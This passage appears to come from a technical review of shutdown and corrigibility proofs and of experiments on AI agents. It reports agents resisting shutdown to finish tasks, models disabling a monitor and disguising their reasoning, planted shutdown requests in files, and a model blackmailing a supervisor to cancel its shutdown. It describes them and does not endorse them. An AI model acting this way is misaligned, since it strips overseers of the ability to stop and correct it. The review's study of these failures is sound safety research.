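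Suppose a chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the other half. If the users know which group they are in and the chatbot obeys them, the unhappy half switch it off and the average is ½. Without vigilance, everyone might leave it on, and the average would be 0, or negative if most users were unhappy. Caution rules out a different failure, in which the chatbot makes itself so indispensable that continuing is worth −1 and stopping is worth −5. A vigilant user would then leave it on but still be worse off than if they had never had it.

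The conditions allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue is better overall, so a vigilant person doesn't stop it. They acknowledge that the approach requires constant supervision.

Nayebi uses this result to show that the five-term robot is beneficial in a single round (Proposition 3). But Theorem 1 establishes only that the robot is obedient. Nayebi assumes that the owner is vigilant and that shutdown is safe, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent itself to ensure that the person is vigilant. The robot's truthfulness helps the owner, but a true message can still omit the fact she needs.

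### Learned terms and many steps

A designer would have to train the robot to estimate the five terms, so Nayebi also proves versions of the theorem that allow for errors. They use the margins by which good behaviour beats bad behaviour in the proof of Theorem 1:

$$\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_3=c\,\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5.$$

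In the example these are 13, 33 and 0.5. Theorem 2 limits the probability that the robot fails to wait, lies or has an impact in a single round to

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the robot's plan falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned score. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is about 2.1%. The abstract speaks of a small mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A robot whose estimates are good on average may be badly wrong in a rare situation.

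Theorem 3 extends this to $T$ steps with a discount factor of $\gamma$. Every margin must now exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

the most that a change now could alter all later scores. The checks of Theorem 3 that follow are original to this report, not taken from Nayebi.

The margin $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$. Three of the weights are larger than $\alpha_4$, so the sum of the weights is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition on $\Delta_3$ therefore requires $1>8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $\gamma<1/9$.

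The other margins tighten this further. Since $\alpha_4$ must exceed $\varepsilon_0$, so must $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_2$. The condition on $\Delta_1$ then gives

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+\tfrac12\varepsilon_0>2\varepsilon_0.$$

The weights therefore add up to more than $5\varepsilon_0$. Putting this into the definition of $\varepsilon_0$ gives $1>10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\gamma<\tfrac1{11}.$$

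A reward one step later must count for less than a tenth as much as a reward now. Even this limit assumes $c=1$, which means the impact penalty is always 0 or 1. The example weights, with $c=0.1$, meet the conditions only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.0017.

The July 2025 appendix derives a limit of 1/3 on the discount factor for $c=1$ by increasing $\alpha_4$, but it doesn't account for the increases in $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ that this requires. For larger discount factors it recommends clipping (capping the rewards). Capping the task reward doesn't help, because the derivation above hardly involves that reward. Scaling down all five terms doesn't help either, because the margins shrink in the same proportion.

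### A motive to stay switched on

Patient agents pose a real problem here, although the proof's failure to cover them doesn't by itself show that they misbehave. Nayebi's definitions don't specify the value of the safety terms after shutdown. If it is zero, a running robot receives 80 per step for waiting and telling the truth, and loses this reward when its owner switches it off.

Suppose she is about to do so. If the robot waits, it scores 80 now and 0 afterwards. If it disables the switch, it scores −85 now, assuming the largest penalties for switch access and impact, and 80 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the later steps are worth 720, far more than the 165 it loses now. The robot therefore disables the switch to keep earning rewards for deference. Hudson's bonus for accepting updates creates the same motive in an agent that isn't myopic.

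A designer could avoid this by scoring good behaviour as 0 and violations as negative, with the same differences between them as before. Staying on then earns no safety reward. If the robot can always avoid a violation, and the smallest weighted loss from one is $m$, an optimal robot never commits one as long as

$$m>\frac{2B\alpha_5}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right side is the most the task could gain from a violation, counted from the step at which it happens. With $\gamma=0.9$, $B=1$ and $\alpha_5=1$, any $m$ above 20 is enough, and the designer can reach it by increasing the safety weights. So an exact guarantee over many steps seems possible without extreme discounting. The guarantee still requires that the robot can work without impact, which was already a problem in a single round.

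### The limits in Theorem 3

When the learned terms or the planning contain errors, Theorem 3 bounds the probability of any violation over $T$ steps. One factor in this bound is

$$1+\frac1\gamma+\frac1{\gamma^2}+\dots+\frac1{\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

The factor is large when $\gamma$ is small, because a robot that heavily discounts the future loses almost nothing by planning a violation at step 10, so its plan can be nearly optimal and still contain one. The table shows the factor for ten steps.

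| Discount factor | Can all the margins be met? | Factor for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | No | About 10 |
| 0.5 | No | 1,023 |
| 0.1 | No | About 1.1 billion |
| 0.05 | Yes, if $c$ is close to 1 | About 540 billion |

When the discount factor is at its limit of 1/11, the factor is about 2.6 billion, and it grows as the discount factor shrinks. With $\gamma=0.05$, $c=1$, $B\alpha_5=0.01$ and the other weights at 2.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, the bound on ten steps is informative only if the total error is below about $3.5\times10^{-13}$. A learned estimate is unlikely to be that accurate in every possible history.

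The theorem also bounds gradual loss of control. Nayebi represents this by a meter $L_t$ between 0 and 1, which starts at 0 and rises when the robot does something risky. If the robot has committed no violation, the probability that the meter ever exceeds $\lambda$ is at most

$$e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}.$$

Even with $\lambda=1$, this bound is about 0.95 for ten steps and 0.995 for a hundred, so the theorem allows about a 95% chance of losing control within ten steps. Its proof also assumes that no action raises the meter on average, which can be false even when there are no violations. For example, an owner may approve ten risky actions that each raise the meter by 0.1, with no lie or unapproved act involved.

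By the third part of the theorem, people benefit if the error is small enough. The permitted error is proportional to $g-B$, where $g$ is the lowest expected task utility in any history without a violation. Since $B$ is the highest task utility possible, $g-B$ can't be positive. Nayebi notes that the condition is meaningful only if $g\ge B$. This requires $g=B$, which makes the permitted error zero. The problem arises because the proof compares the worst safe outcome with the best conceivable result of immediate shutdown. The single-round bound doesn't have this problem. With $g=0.5$ and the example weights, it guarantees a benefit for any $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.16.

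Theorem 3 covers only subagents created by an action that is defined to pass on all five terms. It doesn't cover subagents that the robot assembles by other means. The February 2026 version repeats the theorem with the same margins and bounds, and the January talk doesn't correct them either.

### A finite or an infinite gap

Nayebi calls the five terms lexicographic, meaning that, as with letters in dictionary order, a later term matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. In a true lexicographic order, no amount of task utility makes up for any loss of safety. A weighted sum with finite gaps between the weights behaves this way only if the task reward is bounded and safety losses can't be arbitrarily small.

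Benavoli and colleagues begin their argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) with a person who cares about both the task and the shutdown instruction, and whose preferences about each don't depend on the other. Her utility is then a sum of two parts. If the part for shutdown is fixed, the robot always favours shutdown or always disfavours it, whatever she has said. That part must therefore depend on her instruction, so that stopping is better after "shut down" and continuing is better after "don't shut down". For evasion never to be permissible after "shut down", obedience must be worth infinitely more than the task. Ordinary utilities can't express this because they are Archimedean, meaning that enough copies of a small gain always add up to more than a large one.

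A finite weight and infinite priority lead to different choices when a safety loss is possible but not certain. Suppose a plan makes the off-switch 1% less likely to work. With the example weight of 40, the robot's score for switch access falls by 0.4. If the plan also raises its task score by 1 and changes nothing else, the robot accepts it. If switch access has infinite priority, the robot refuses the plan, and would refuse even if the switch became only one part in a billion less likely to work.

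But almost everything a robot does slightly changes the reliability of its switch, if only by wearing out the floor near it. A robot that gives reliability infinite priority would therefore always choose the option that keeps the switch most reliable, and the task would matter only in exact ties. The designer could ignore differences below some threshold, but would then have to decide how much risk to accept, as with a finite gap. This objection is weaker against Benavoli and colleagues' own proposal, which gives priority to obeying an explicit instruction. They admit that such preferences are hard to learn from people's choices.

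Giving deference infinite priority also doesn't remove the robot's motive to stay switched on. If waiting earns +1 and disabling the switch earns −1, the robot loses 2 units of deference now by disabling it. With $\gamma=0.9$, it can gain 9 units later by waiting at every step, so it disables the switch. This happens even if deference outranks everything else, because both the loss and the gain are in the deference term.

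### Checking an agent from outside

All these guarantees depend on the robot keeping its five terms. An attacker might overwrite them, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary agent after such an attack.

Proposition 4 shows that no program can check the safety of every agent in every environment over unlimited time. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program $P$, we can build an agent that runs $P$ internally and does nothing else unless $P$ stops, in which case it commits a forbidden act. A perfect safety checker could determine whether this agent ever misbehaves, and therefore whether $P$ stops, which Turing's result rules out.

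Nayebi extends this to checkers that can call on an oversight method such as a debate between AI systems. A checker can still confirm that an agent is dangerous by simulating it until it misbehaves, but it can't always confirm that an agent is safe, because the agent may misbehave after the simulation stops. It is still possible to prove a particular agent safe, as Theorem 1 does for one design in one game.

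If the number of steps is fixed, a computer can in principle check the agent by going through every possible course of events. The stronger claim in Proposition 5 is that a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within those steps is exactly zero. The test runs the agent many times, adds some noise to each result for privacy, and declares the agent safe if the average rate of misbehaviour is below ¼. But an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would normally pass, so passing does not show that the probability is zero.

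The claim still fails with a better threshold. Suppose the environment supplies random bits, and the agent uses them as truth values in a logical formula and misbehaves only if the formula comes out true. The agent is exactly safe if and only if no combination of values makes the formula true. A fast test for exact safety would therefore also determine whether any given formula can be made true, which most computer scientists believe no fast method can do.

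Sampling can support a weaker conclusion. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, an inspector can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one run in a thousand. Nayebi recommends repeating such audits instead of relying on a universal filter. Each audit covers only the steps the inspector simulates, in environments like those in the test, so an agent that waits longer before misbehaving would pass every time.

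## Do trained systems meet the assumptions of the proofs?

The theorems so far concern agents defined by equations, but developers make today's AI systems by training them. A theorem applies to a trained system only if that system meets the theorem's conditions.

### Four shared assumptions

Most of the proofs assume that the agent maximises a utility function its designer knows and has an accurate model of what its actions will cause. They also assume that it has a null action that really amounts to doing nothing, and that it finds the best plan or one almost as good.

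Some results change only slightly when the agent makes small planning errors. Suppose the agent's chosen plan may be worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best one. Inaction is worth at least 0 to an AUP agent, so the chosen plan is worth at least $-\varepsilon$. A plan that begins with a scaled penalty of $c$ is worth at most $1-c$, so the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above $1+\varepsilon$. An error of up to 0.05 therefore raises the limit from 1 to 1.05. Results with narrow margins are more fragile. In the earlier off-switch example with a budget of 1.5, disabling the switch was only about 0.03 worse than leaving it alone, so an agent with the same error might disable it.

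Language models assign probabilities to possible outputs, and a program usually draws one at random instead of picking the best option. If an agent has a 0.1% probability of disabling a switch at each opportunity, it will do so about once in a thousand opportunities, so a guarantee that it never does is false.

Errors in the agent's model can matter even if its planning is perfect, because the agent uses that model to calculate its own penalty. Suppose disabling the switch gains 0.6 and has a true scaled penalty of 1.2, but the agent estimates the penalty at 0.4. It then expects a net gain of 0.2 and disables the switch.

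The null action is also not obvious for a language model agent. It could be an empty reply, a command to wait or a decision to end the session, and these have different effects. An agent that is moving records between two databases may leave both unusable if it sends an empty reply halfway through. AUP would not penalize that reply if the designer had chosen the empty reply as the null action.

### Reward and the trained system's goal

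Turner later added a more basic objection to his own 2018 post on AUP, warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He writes that in many cases a reward is more like a learning rate for a single training example, which sets how much that example changes the system.

A simple training method called REINFORCE illustrates this. The system's parameters $\theta$ determine the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After it takes the action and receives a reward $r$, the method changes the parameters by

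$$\Delta\theta=\eta\, r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the last factor is the direction that makes $a$ more likely. The reward and the learning rate appear only as a product, so doubling either one doubles the change. A negative reward makes the action less likely. Nothing in the formula requires the system to represent the reward or to aim at it.

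Turner's theorems still hold for an agent that calculates its penalised utility and searches for the plan that maximises it, as his planning agents did in gridworlds. For a network trained with a penalised reward, the theorems describe the policy that would get the most reward in training, which may differ from the policy the network learned.

This can happen because the system never tries the relevant action. Suppose it disables its switch once in a million episodes, and training lasts 10,000 episodes. The chance that it ever receives the penalty is then only about 1%, so the penalty will usually have no effect on this system, whether its scaled size is 2 or 0.2.

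It can also happen because the training situations are too similar. Suppose the off-switch is a red button in every training room. A network could learn not to interfere with shutdown, or just not to touch red buttons, and would earn the same reward either way. If the off-switch is later a command on a screen, the rule about red buttons won't stop the network from interfering with it.

A less radical view is that a trained agent does pursue a goal, but the training data only partly determine it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves a result about such an agent when it enters a situation with entirely new states, where it can shut down or continue. For any goal that fits the training data and makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of $n$ states to which the agent could keep returning gives $n$ other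 goals. These fit the training data equally well, because none of the states occurred in training, and avoiding shutdown is the better choice under all of them. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, or 90% if $n=9$. This fraction counts every compatible goal equally, but training may favour some over others.

Hudson expects the corrigibility transformation to help even if the trained system doesn't maximise any goal, because training would always reward accepting an update more than refusing it, and would never reinforce giving something up to avoid one. This argument is compatible with Turner's view of reward, but it is informal, and Hudson's theorem doesn't cover such a system.

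Experiments can test whether a system meets a theorem's assumptions, but not whether the theorem is valid. If a system does what a valid theorem rules out, at least one assumption is false for that system. The assumptions may also be false for a system that behaves as predicted. For example, a language model may accept shutdown because its developers trained it to follow instructions, without having the stable preferences that the theorems describe.

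### Gridworld tests of impact penalties

The early tests came close to meeting the assumptions by design. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues compared learned a value for every action in every state over 10,000 episodes, and used a perfect model to predict the results of inaction. Each test had 20 runs. The researchers chose each penalty's weight using a score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designer wanted. A designer outside a gridworld has no such score, so the results show only how well each penalty can do with a well-chosen weight.

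One of their gridworlds has a box in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to where the agent can move it again. A penalty based on how hard it is to return to the baseline state failed this test because either push makes an exact return impossible, so both received the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed because they give a larger penalty to the corner push, which removes more options.

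With the stepwise baseline, both measures also passed the earlier sushi and vase tests. The starting-state baseline failed the sushi test, and the inaction baseline usually failed the vase test. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test the stepwise baseline on the off-switch, because their way of calculating rollouts requires a deterministic environment. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the versions of both measures that penalise only losses. With the starting-state baseline, agents left the switch alone under all the penalties, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues had found that an AUP agent with the starting-state baseline disabled the switch in the same gridworld, so the result can depend on how the agent is implemented, even in a very small environment.

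Turner found a similar problem in the sushi restaurant environment. He attributed one clingy result to the way the agent learned, because a planning agent that used the same learned values behaved well. Planning agents could also behave oddly. In a gridworld where the agent has to cross a dog's path, the AUP agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross, because until then the penalty for entering the path included what would happen if the agent stopped there.

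In 2020, Turner and others tested AUP in the larger worlds of SafeLife, an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This is evidence that AUP can limit damage in more complex worlds, but it doesn't test the shutdown theorems.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

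In more recent experiments, researchers have trained agents to have the properties in the corrigibility theorems. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The agents collect coins in a gridworld with a button that delays the end of the run. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button.

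The agent plays the same gridworld repeatedly and can't tell one run from another. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns the reward

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier runs of the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Repeating a length lowers the reward.

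Suppose $\lambda=0.9$, there are two lengths and two runs, and the agent always collects all it can. It earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns about 0.95 if it chooses the same length again and about 1.05 if it chooses the other. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.95 in total, while one that chooses at random earns about 2.00 on average. Alternating would earn more, but the agent doesn't know which run it is in.

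Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible for that length. In their nine gridworlds, agents trained with REINFORCE learned to do both. They needed only slightly more runs than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins effectively.

The training method can matter as much as the reward. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in another gridworld, where an agent trained with Rainbow, which learns the value of each action, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, which adjusts the agent's policy directly, learned to resist it. An earlier theorem about safely interruptible agents predicted the Rainbow result, but it doesn't cover methods such as A2C.

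Cullen and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train neural networks. On gridworlds that the networks hadn't seen, neutrality rose from 0 to about 0.75, where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often. The networks also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for networks trained with an ordinary reward. The networks with the ordinary reward did better on the training gridworlds.

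Cullen and colleagues then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a short job and a long job, with a better and a worse result to choose from for each. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing the long job fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

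In a harder test, the models could change when shutdown would happen, but only by giving something up. In one prompt, a model has to draft a speech for a mayor.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Make late shutdown more likely | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An ordinary maximiser would influence shutdown to gain half a point, but a neutral agent would not, because doing so loses a point whether shutdown comes early or late. None of the training prompts involved probabilities, so this tested whether the training carried over to a new kind of choice.

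| | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of prompts where this was the most likely answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training clearly helped, but a fully neutral agent would have 0% in the first row as well. The models therefore don't meet all the conditions of Thornley's proof. They may still prefer some lengths to others in the new prompts, or violate another condition.

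Cullen and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to each listed answer. The models had no actual control over their shutdown, so the results are weaker evidence of what they would do if they had it.

### Tests of the corrigibility transformation

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In the first, two tiles on the way to the target can trigger shutdown requests, but the designer has approved only one of the tiles. The agent should disable the unapproved tile and accept any request from the approved one. Agents trained on the transformed reward usually did so. Agents almost never did so if they were trained on the ordinary reward, received extra reward for accepting requests, or could not refuse requests.

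In the second gridworld, an agent earns rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. The transformation kept the agent closest to the intended behaviour. A large bonus for updates did almost as well, but agents with that bonus often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one that would trigger an update.

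Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. In two versions, Hudson told them to pass the tests, but mentioned in only one that they could disable the monitor. A third version gave them the transformed goal.

| Average over three models | Pass the tests | Pass the tests, told how to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
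|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown, and the models still cheated as often as before. Hudson's theorem predicts both results, but the models received the transformed goal only as an instruction. The experiment shows that models can follow such an instruction, but it doesn't show that training on the transformed reward would produce the myopic maximiser in the theorem.

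### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In a 2026 study described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading language models that had no special training or instructions of this kind. The models worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

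An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

The models may have partly misunderstood what they were supposed to do. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) told three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. According to Thorstad, this removed the resistance completely. The resistance also disappeared when the models learned that they would be shut down and wiped because a more capable system would replace them. That is hard to explain if the models resisted because they valued their own survival, since being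 wiped threatens survival more than an interruption does.

The effect of wording also matters for Thornley's theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it interferes. A model that stops interfering when asked to may value obeying the request, which would violate this assumption. Or it may have no stable preference at all, and these experiments don't show which is true.

Thorstad warns against drawing conclusions about catastrophes from the study. It used one task in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

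### Shutdown requests during software work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) provides broader evidence. It reports 63,000 tests across seven models. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a shutdown request and records how a model responds. The recordings came from 50 tasks in each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from 50 real sessions between developers and AI agents. The request had six wordings, each inserted at ten points.

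The models could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developer sessions.

In a smaller set of tests without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. A model should ignore a planted request, because anyone who can edit a file could have written it.

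| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

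Without a signature check, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with planted ones. Most of the theorems exclude this problem by assuming that the shutdown button works only for the right person and that the agent knows when somebody has pressed it.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every refusal, because in the developer sessions 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In about a quarter, the model gave the task as its reason for continuing. Kimi received a warning about its token budget with an instruction to stop at once, and treated it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The models complied most often when they were told that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect of agents that continue in order to finish their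 task.

Explicit refusals were a minority on the two benchmarks. Most non-compliant models issued the next command for the task, so someone who monitored only refusals and requests for delay would have missed them.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the benchmarks and 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. Low rates of resistance on the benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than low rates in the developer sessions.

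The tests covered only goals given in the models' instructions, so they don't show how a model would pursue a harmful goal acquired in training. They also began only after a shutdown request had arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant. Turner's shutdown theorem has the same gap. Thorstad describes a case of this kind from 2025. In a test with fictional emails, Claude 4 learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.
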